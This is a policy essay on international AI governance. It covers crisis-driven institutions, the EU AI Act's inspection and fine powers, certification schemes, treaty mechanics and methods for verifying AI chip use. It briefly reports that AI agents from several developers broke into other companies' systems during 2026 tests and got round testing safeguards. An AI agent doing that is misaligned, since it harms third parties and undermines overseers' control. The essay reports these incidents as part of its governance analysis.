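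The European Union has gone furthest in regulating developers in its own market, but Wilkinson and colleagues say it has retreated from safety towards "competitiveness". They attribute this to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and worries about growth. They find that Britain, too, put American investment ahead of the AI regulation it had promised.

These governments became more ambitious in the autumn of 2026, when many European states backed the 21-country statement and Britain began seeking its Manchester Compact. On 26 September, Singapore, which also signed the statement, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause but still wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards.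 He named the conventions on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

Singapore's two examples, the conventions on the law of the sea and climate change, would lead to very different AI treaties. Governments opened the law of the sea conference in 1973 and adopted a convention with compulsory dispute settlement in 1982. It took effect in 1994, and the United States never joined. Governments negotiated the climate convention in 15 months, and it took effect less than two years later, but it set no binding limits on emissions. Singapore has not yet had to choose between these models because it has only asked for talks.

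Middle powers also have limited influence over the United States and China. Leicht argues that they know less about AI than the governments they want to constrain, and that the two leaders may suspect them of trying to slow the leaders down in order to catch up. Middle powers also fear losing access to American chips and models. Leicht's claim about knowledge now fits Britain poorly, since its AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers of frontier models, but middle powers still depend on American technology.

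### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. A visible disaster concentrates attention, weakens the groups that normally block change and lets a few officials decide quickly. The paper identifies four conditions for lasting reform: leaders must present the event as a shared crisis, someone must have recognised authority to act, suitable institutions must already exist, and the main powers' interests must be close enough to sustain the change.

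The Chernobyl disaster is a strong precedent in their favour. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA exactly five months later. One requires states to give early notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and it took effect a month after adoption. The other covers emergency assistance. Neither created inspectors or penalties, and governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. That treaty relies on members reviewing one another's reports. The crisis produced binding law quickly, but the conventions required little that governments would refuse in an emergency.

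The 2008 financial crisis had a similar result. It quickly led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system but cannot punish a government. It also led to Basel III, which many regulators have yet to implement fully. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the crisis mainly gave more power to institutions that already existed, such as central banks and finance ministries. They think an AI crisis would have the best chance of producing comprehensive rules if it hurt all the major powers equally, as the banking failures did.

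A cyberattack may be a closer guide to the effects of an AI incident. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion. Afterwards, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies and clarified some norms of state behaviour, but they did not create an international inspectorate.

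Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, takes a similar view in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), writing that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He cites the world wars, which led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the atomic bombings that preceded the IAEA. He accepts that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible, but treats climate change as a warning that a slow crisis may not be enough, even when scientists largely agree.

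This claim allows too much time between a crisis and its effect. Governments founded the IAEA 12 years after Hiroshima and gave it little to inspect. Chesterman traces the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War, but chemical inspectors did not start work until 1997. With gaps this long, almost any institution can be linked to some earlier disaster. The World Trade Organization's binding rulings and the Financial Action Task Force's lists both gave real force to international rules, but they did not follow any single disaster.

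### What COVID-19 did for the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted every major economy at once, so it should have been an ideal case for the crisis thesis. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted the text on 20 May 2025. By then the United States had left the talks and announced that it would leave the WHO.

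The WHO Pandemic Agreement took almost three and a half years to negotiate and gives the organisation little power. The text expressly denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination requirements on a country. Governments also postponed one of their hardest disputes, over what countries that share samples of a dangerous virus should receive in return. They left it to an annex, which they aimed to adopt by May 2026, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is adopted. Even on that schedule, the first signature would come almost four and a half years after the decision to negotiate, and the agreement would then need 60 ratifications.

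The same pandemic produced faster results through an older treaty. The International Health Regulations already required states to report dangerous outbreaks. In June 2024, governments adopted amendments that, among other changes, created a new alert level for pandemics. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them but could not delay them for other states. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view that a crisis produces change most effectively through existing institutions, and weakens the hope that a crisis will produce a strong new one.

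The Pandemic Agreement also shows a risk in Chatham House's recommendation that governments draft treaty frameworks now for use in a crisis. Chatham House suggests that the drafters could make progress by "deferring complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" to a later stage. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement similarly deferred difficult questions to an annex, which then had to be finished before any country could sign the agreement. An AI framework that left out inspection might be ready when a crisis came, but governments might then have to negotiate inspection during the crisis.

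### How governments responded to the break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's computer systems during a test. Anthropic also disclosed similar breaches, and in August Meta became the third major developer to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). These incidents are an early test of the crisis thesis, although they caused far less harm than the disasters its supporters have in mind.

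Leaders had raised the problem by September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Finnish publication of the 21-country statement, cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The White House accord's promise about hacking responds to the same concern. Norway and Finland then hosted a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used the meeting to propose an international trial of incident reporting, so that other countries and companies could learn from failures.

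On 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies jointly pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The declaration opens by calling for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including its security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

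| Date in 2026 | Response | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 21-country statement | Recommendations |
| Late September | US-China incident channel | Communication, on terms still to be settled |
| 26 September | Singapore's proposed UN convention | Nothing yet |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits |
| 28 October | Singapore's proposed trial of incident reporting | Nothing yet |
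| 9 November | Paris declaration | A pledge to test models and share warnings |
| 12 November | British-Norwegian statement | An intention to cooperate |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact announced | Negotiations in 2027 |

This is a lot of diplomacy for ten weeks, and some of it would probably not have happened without the incidents, but none of it gives an international body the right to inspect a developer. Governments had adopted a binding duty to report nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, whereas at the same point after the OpenAI break-in they had a pledge to share warnings and a proposal for a trial.

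The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody died in the AI incidents and governments had no AI equivalent of the IAEA where they could negotiate. There were also other pressures. The White House accord came five weeks before the US midterm elections, and The Straits Times cites a poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A worse incident might still produce stronger rules, but this one shows that an alarming event can change what leaders talk about within weeks without changing the American preference for voluntary terms.

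### Would better verification change the outcome?

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they can tell whether others are keeping to it. In May 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their launchers for long-range missiles, largely because satellites could count missile silos and submarines without anyone entering the other country. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count, and both countries responded by fitting more warheads to each missile. A cap on AI chips could have a similar weakness, because it wouldn't limit improvements in software.

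However, good verification isn't enough to bring a treaty into force. The worldwide network for monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 planned stations, most of which are already working. When the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, opponents doubted that the network could detect small tests. It has since detected all six tests that North Korea announced. The Senate has not voted again, and the treaty is still not in force 30 years after governments adopted it. This favours Roger's explanation over rational design theory, because the technical problem became much easier to solve but the political problem in the US did not.

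Leicht sees the same gap in AI. He accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification methods, but argues that governments would still have to trust those methods in a "highly paranoid international environment". Inspectors might learn how much computing power went into a model or how many parameters it has, and either fact could help a rival. Checks before release would also slow a developer down. Both problems would remain even if every test worked perfectly.

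American policy has so far added to the secrecy. In August 2026, the US government reviewed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to Nolan. There may be good security reasons for this, since someone could use a published test for dangerous abilities to design a model that passes it. But other governments can't adopt a standard they aren't allowed to read, and would have to take the results on trust.

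### How much do the companies decide?

AI companies can influence a design because they have the expertise, computers and models that any regulator would need. Chesterman argues that a few private firms now make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. He points to the Global Digital Compact, in which governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

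DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol fits this explanation, since the company stood to gain from common rules and a market for substitutes. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention counts against it. Governments adopted the convention in May 2003 despite strong opposition from cigarette companies, and it took effect less than two years later. It requires them to protect health policy from the industry's interests. But tobacco was easier to regulate than AI, because governments saw it mainly as a cause of disease and a source of tax revenue, and none expected it to decide a contest between great powers.

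The clearest evidence of company influence on AI rules is the US executive order of June 2026, which lets the government examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, while the signed order allows about a month. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. If lobbying caused the whole change, it removed about 60 of the 76 days these officials wanted cut. The industry also has money to spend on politics. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

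But the companies do not always get what they ask for. By the time they signed the White House accord, Anthropic's chief executive had called for compulsory tests backed by fines, and Google and OpenAI were working with Anthropic on a standards body that all three had wanted the federal government to oversee. The administration gave them something weaker. A company may ask for regulation in public and work against it in private, and Chesterman thinks technology companies often accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Even so, lobbying against strict rules can't easily explain why the government declined to provide the oversight that the largest developers had asked for.

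The companies also disagree with one another. Nolan reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the unpublished evaluation framework. Critics feared it would give a head start to the companies that had seen it. Company preferences therefore seem to explain details such as the length of a review better than they explain whether a regulator has any power over developers.

### Do rival blocs prevent a common body?

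Rivalry can split an international body into competing clubs. Governments then join the club that offers more and demands less, so a club that imposes strict rules risks losing members. This happened in satellite communications during the Cold War. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, with an American company initially holding 61 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union and its allies founded Intersputnik in 1971. Each bloc got a working body fairly quickly, but neither body had any authority over the other bloc's satellites.

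WAICO and Pax Silica look like a similar division in AI. Leicht expects any Chinese-led process to fail without equally strong American support, because countries that join it risk their access to American chips and models. But WAICO has 29 founding members, so many governments are either willing to take that risk or have little such access to lose. Leicht is probably right, though, that neither bloc could create an inspectorate the other would accept.

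Leicht's favourite precedent, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, shows that rivals can still agree on strong inspections. In July of that year, the United States, China, Russia and three European powers concluded a deal with Iran that capped its uranium enrichment and gave inspectors extensive access. The deal was quick by the standards of arms control, and the parties began to carry it out six months later. It was not a treaty, so President Obama did not need the Senate to ratify it, and President Trump could abandon it in May 2018. However, the United States, China and Russia were restraining a fourth country, and none of them had to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

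Rivals might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists or smaller states. Agreeing to inspect American and Chinese developers would be much harder. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump described AI as a race with no "second place" only days after agreeing to the incident channel with China. The two positions are compatible, since a warning channel doesn't make either country slow down.

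### Should governments prepare to react instead?

Leicht concludes that meaningful agreement before very powerful AI arrives is "nearly impossible", because the leading states have little to gain from it and governments disagree about how important AI will be. Their views will also keep changing as AI advances, so by the time talks ended, they might all reject a compromise they would have accepted at the start.

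His example is the EU's AI Act. It began as a technical law on a marginal subject, and officials negotiated it as such. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over. They had different priorities and little reason to respect the bargains their officials had struck earlier, and the law almost failed. An international negotiation would involve more governments and last longer, so it could go through several such reversals.

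Leicht would therefore put most effort into preparing for a crisis. He expects leaders to improvise narrow deals at emergency summits, as they did with Iran. He wants researchers to have short, modular proposals ready, so that a government could accept one part without the rest, and to help middle powers learn enough about AI to contribute. He admits that rushed diplomacy is dangerous and cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice and imposed terms that helped to destabilise Germany.

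Some later events fit his forecast. The US-China incident channel came out of a meeting between two leaders, covers one narrow problem and required no new organisation. The slower UN process has produced a panel and a dialogue with no power over developers.

The best reply is that governments' reactions also depend on what they have built beforehand. Inspecting a data centre takes trained staff, tested methods and some agreement on access. Governments can't create these overnight at an emergency summit. After Chernobyl, they negotiated through the IAEA, and after COVID-19 they amended the existing International Health Regulations faster than they could finish a new treaty. The Iran deal itself relied on IAEA inspectors, who could start work within months because the agency had spent almost 60 years learning how to measure uranium.

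## Could an AI body be both quick and strong?

An AI body could be both quick and strong if its members already controlled something developers need and could act under existing laws. The European Union comes closest. Since August 2026 it has been able to examine models, fine their developers and keep a model off its market. Other designs would shorten particular delays, such as ratification, but none would have power over a model that an American or Chinese developer kept in its own country unless that country's government agreed.

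| Design | Who must consent | How soon it could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards under national or regional law | Each legislature, separately | Already in force in the EU | Models that nobody sells in that market |
| Certification of whole jurisdictions | Governments of the main markets | Perhaps one to two years | Members may not dare to exclude a large economy |
| Technical rules that update by tacit acceptance | All parties at the start, then a majority | About 18 months per update | Opponents can block the vote |
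| Provisional application of a treaty | Governments that can act under existing law | Weeks or months after signature | Easy to leave |
| Duties that start at a trigger | All parties, in advance | When the trigger occurs | Disputes over whether it has occurred |

### Shared standards enforced at home

Governments can agree on common standards for testing and reporting without a treaty, and each can then enforce them on companies that sell in its territory. A willing government doesn't have to wait for the others.

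The EU's AI Act shows how strong this kind of enforcement can be. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers over general-purpose models that the European Commission can use in turn. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

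The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

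The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and the same level of access as the developer's own employees. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation.

The EU's powers took more than five years to arrive after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, even though the EU already had a parliament, courts and a single market. Enforcement may be slow too. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

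The Commission's first test comes from the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in summer 2026. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument were rejected, the world's strongest AI regulator would have no power over the kind of accident that most alarmed governments in 2026.

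A case might take about two years, judging by one under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a fine over the AI incidents would come around the end of 2028.

A fine may also cost less than compliance. Suppose a developer earns €30 billion a year and would lose €100 million for each week it delayed a new model. The largest possible fine, €900 million, would equal the losses from nine weeks of delay. If the developer expected safety work to take longer, it might risk the fine, especially if it doubted that the Commission would impose the maximum. Losing the European market would be a much heavier penalty.

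Other governments could increase that penalty by setting the same conditions for their own markets. They could also reuse the EU's findings instead of each building a full inspectorate. But a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it only inside its own laboratory. The United States could also retaliate against governments that restricted American models.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

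*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards and had a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. In one version, each country would license training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

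Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government's supervision falls short. China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that do badly.

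Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to organise to impose a penalty, and each hopes that another will bear the cost, but under this rule they would have to organise to avoid imposing one. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that if a major market left, others might follow and this stricter version could collapse.

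The scheme needs no treaty, because governments would enforce it through national trade laws. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle its structure within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the aviation agency's founding convention in about a month in late 1944. More than three years after they published the plan, no government has set up such an organisation.

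Enforcement in aviation developed slowly. The Chicago Convention took effect in 1947, but the United States began assessing foreign regulators only in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits started in 1999. In shipping, the IMO's audits became compulsory in 2016. An AI body could adopt these methods more quickly than aviation and shipping developed them, but it would still have to write its standards and train auditors.

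Import bans would be difficult to apply to AI because, while an airport can identify an airline, a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. A ban on selling access to the model would be easier to enforce. Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle, since Trager and colleagues argue that its exceptions for safety and national security could cover the restrictions. Governments might still have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

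The hardest case would be a large country that failed its audit. Refusing to certify the United States would mean restricting trade with the world's largest economy, and few governments would do that over AI standards.

### Technical rules that update without ratification

Tacit acceptance, the procedure in shipping law that treats silence as consent, speeds up changes to a treaty already in force. Governments turned to it because amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 convention, technical amendments take effect unless enough parties object.

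This can produce strong rules quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wrote a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004. Under the code, port officials can inspect a ship, detain it or refuse it entry.

An AI treaty could put its limits on computing power in an annex and update them in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues describe one draft treaty that would have the parties review its threshold at least once a year, and cite researchers who favour revisions as often as every couple of months. The EU has a faster method for its own threshold of 10²⁵ operations: the Commission can change it by a delegated act, without full approval from the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes.

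Even tacit acceptance might be too slow for AI. Suppose that every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability. An amendment that took 16 months to come into force would have to set a limit at a quarter of the present level to restrict the same ability on its first day. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a formula into the treaty, such as one that cuts the limit automatically every six months unless the parties vote to stop it.

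The original treaty would still need ratification, and governments would have to accept in advance that their silence could bind them. Under MARPOL, parties with half the world's shipping tonnage can block an amendment. An AI treaty that copied this rule but replaced tonnage with computing power would give the United States a veto, because it has well over half the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Opponents can also stop an amendment before tacit acceptance begins by preventing its adoption, as the failed shipping charge showed.

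### Applying a treaty before ratification

Provisional application lets governments apply a treaty without waiting for ratification. Its best-known success is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Twenty-three governments concluded it on 30 October 1947, and eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, began to apply it on 1 January 1948. They meant the provisional arrangement to last until a permanent trade organisation took over, but the US Congress never approved that organisation, and the arrangement continued for 47 years.

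The GATT was quick partly because governments had to follow much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could withdraw on 60 days' notice. An AI treaty with the same terms would have little immediate effect in the United States, where the presidential order of June 2026 made government access to new models voluntary. A president could start sharing incident reports at once, but would probably need a new law before inspectors could demand entry to a laboratory.

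Provisional application can bring in inspectors quickly if an inspectorate already exists. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and agreed to apply it immediately instead of waiting the usual 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. They oversaw the destruction of the weapons Syria declared, but the government had not declared everything.

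Governments may hesitate to apply demanding treaties provisionally. Russia signed an energy treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia has refused to pay, but the award shows that a provisionally applied treaty can be as binding as a ratified one.

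### Duties that wait for a trigger

A conditional agreement sets out duties now that take effect only if a stated event occurs. Governments that doubt dangerous AI is near would give up little by signing. Signatories could settle the terms before knowing who would be ahead in AI when the duties began, and could train inspectors in the meantime. They would then not have to negotiate everything during a crisis.

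Choosing a trigger is difficult. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and developers have already trained models above all of these. A trigger at any of those levels would start the duties immediately, which would remove most of the reason for a conditional agreement.

Governments could instead wait until a model showed a particular dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who wants tests that would persuade the public and policymakers. One example is a randomised trial of whether a model could help untrained people create a biological weapon. Such a trial would be better evidence than a written biology test, but it would take longer, and organisers would have to make sure nobody learned to build a real weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that current evaluations can't certify a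 model as safe, so a trigger based on them might miss a real danger.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred. If the decision must be unanimous, the country whose model caused the concern can block it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. A party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran from them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But even this automatic penalty depended on governments being willing to apply it, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

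### What can inspectors verify now?

All five designs depend on being able to detect violations. Inspectors could already check where many chips are and interview the people who use them, but they can't yet reliably confirm what a hostile state's chips are computing.

| Commitment | Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep exported chips at declared sites | Visits and remote video | Available now | Chips whose owners nobody has traced |
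| Build no secret data centres | Satellites, power records and intelligence | Available now for large sites | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Report large training runs on rented computers | Cloud billing records and workload classifiers | Available now with cooperative providers | Deliberate disguise |
| Keep a training run below a limit | Meters built into chips | About 5.5 to 8 years away | No working prototype |
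| Test models before release | Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Nearly ready | Staff may lie or stay silent |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies on-site inspection as an established but invasive method. Remote video is less intrusive once inspectors have set it up. Both can show that chips are where a buyer promised to keep them, but not what the chips are doing.

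Finding chips that nobody has declared is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips, although a government with intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

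A site just below that size could still train a powerful model. If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the site uses 40 per cent of this capacity, ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

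Methods for checking what chips are used for are less mature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has tested them systematically against customers who disguise their work.

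Even a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are secret training runs, and the classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the secret runs and 495 innocent jobs, so only about one alert in six would be correct. Inspectors would need a second check before they accused anyone.

Meters built into chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, an inspectorate could rely on them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the meters need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because a tamper-proof meter is unrealistic.

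*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent checks, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. Some use the chips or sensors attached to them, and a determined state could probably get round these until the technology improves. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and need relatively little preparation. Governments could therefore start with these human sources and site visits and add technical checks later, but under an early agreement they would have to accept a good deal of uncertainty about compliance.

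### A worked case: three chip suppliers

Suppose the United States, Taiwan and South Korea agreed to sell advanced AI chips only to certified states. These countries have leverage because they are home to the main suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

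The United States, South Korea and Taiwan would probably avoid a treaty. Neither Washington nor Seoul formally recognises Taiwan as a state, and the US Senate might not approve one. The three could instead change their own export rules in parallel and sign a joint statement explaining the standard.

| Months after signature | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Each supplier changes its export rules and hires auditors |
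| 6–12 | Auditors examine the first 40 states |
| 12 | Sales to uncertified states stop |
| 18 | Inspectors find chips missing in a certified state |
| 20 | The state's time to explain runs out |

A shortage of staff could delay the second step. If a team of five needs three months for each audit, examining 40 states in six months would take 20 teams, or 100 auditors. That is almost three times the size of the EU's evaluation unit.

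In month 18, inspectors visit a data centre that bought 20,000 chips and find only 17,000. The operator blames poor records. The state has 60 days to find the missing chips, and in that time it emerges that a dealer has resold them abroad. On the same assumptions as before, 3,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days. That is below the EU's threshold but six times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training.

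The suppliers must now decide whether to stop sales. If the state spends $6 billion a year on their chips, a suspension costs their companies $500 million a month, and those companies will lobby for leniency. The state may also be an ally. The penalty would be more credible if a rule suspended the certificate automatically unless all three suppliers voted to keep it. But the 17,000 remaining chips would still work, so the penalty would take effect only gradually, and the missing chips would be out of the inspectors' reach.

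China would almost certainly refuse certification on these terms, since it objects to giving outsiders access to confidential models. It already faces American controls on advanced chips, so the threat of losing supplies would affect it less than most countries. It would probably invest more in its own chip industry and offer Chinese chips or cloud services to other states that failed their audits. It could make these offers through WAICO, the organisation it founded in 2026.

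China could also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, then suspended them after Presidents Trump and Xi met. It could put pressure on the large memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix have in China. Taiwan would run the greatest risk, because China claims the island as its territory and could respond with military threats. China would probably complain to the World Trade Organization too, but an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, could stall any ruling.

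A more serious problem for the agreement would be certifying the United States. If American laboratories needed no audit, China and many other countries would see the standard as another export control. If American laboratories did need one, Taiwan and South Korea would have to be ready to stop supplying chips to the country that protects them militarily, which is hard to imagine. The agreement could start within about a year and have real power over most chip buyers, but it would have the least power over the two countries that build most frontier models.

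One solution would be to offer China chips if it accepted the same inspections as the United States. Both countries would then gain from certification. But the two governments would have to agree on the terms, so the suppliers could no longer set up the full scheme without them.

### Should anyone have this much power?

A body that can inspect models and stop shipments could misuse both powers. Inspectors might steal secrets for their governments, and a state that controlled an off switch built into chips could shut down a rival's hospitals or army. Baker and colleagues share some of these concerns and warn that verification could concentrate power and hinder innovation. They would limit verification to operations that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any penalty that used the monitoring equipment.

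Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to each country's own regulator, so that the international body sees as little confidential information as possible. This protects secrets but makes it easier for a government to cover up for its own companies. The EU has tried to protect developers through procedure. Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. But when the Commission uses a developer's model, it can also require the developer not to log that use. This prevents the developer from tracking the evaluation, but it also removes evidence that could show an official misused the access.

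Another objection is that a strong body could enforce a bad rule for decades. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and officials who write limits in a hurry may choose the wrong ones. The GATT's provisional terms show how long a stopgap can last. An expiry date would force governments to reconsider, but it would also let opponents end the whole agreement by refusing to renew it. A better compromise might be to let specific limits expire but keep the inspectors and their right of access, so that the body could still gather evidence for a better rule.

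Poorer countries would most often complain of being excluded. A few rich states would write the standard, and everyone else would have to meet it or lose access to chips. The Financial Action Task Force has worked much like this. Trager and colleagues reply that certification could be cheap for a country with no frontier developers, particularly if the international body supplied inspectors on request. They also propose giving such countries seats on its board and a share of the benefits of safe AI.

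These concessions would help, but they would not give poorer countries equal influence. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may not join without extra votes or permanent seats, and that a small club would start faster but have less legitimacy. The founders could promise in writing to admit any state that met the standard and to give new members a vote on later changes. Without that promise, excluded governments would have good reason to see the body as a way to keep them behind, and to seek chips from China instead.
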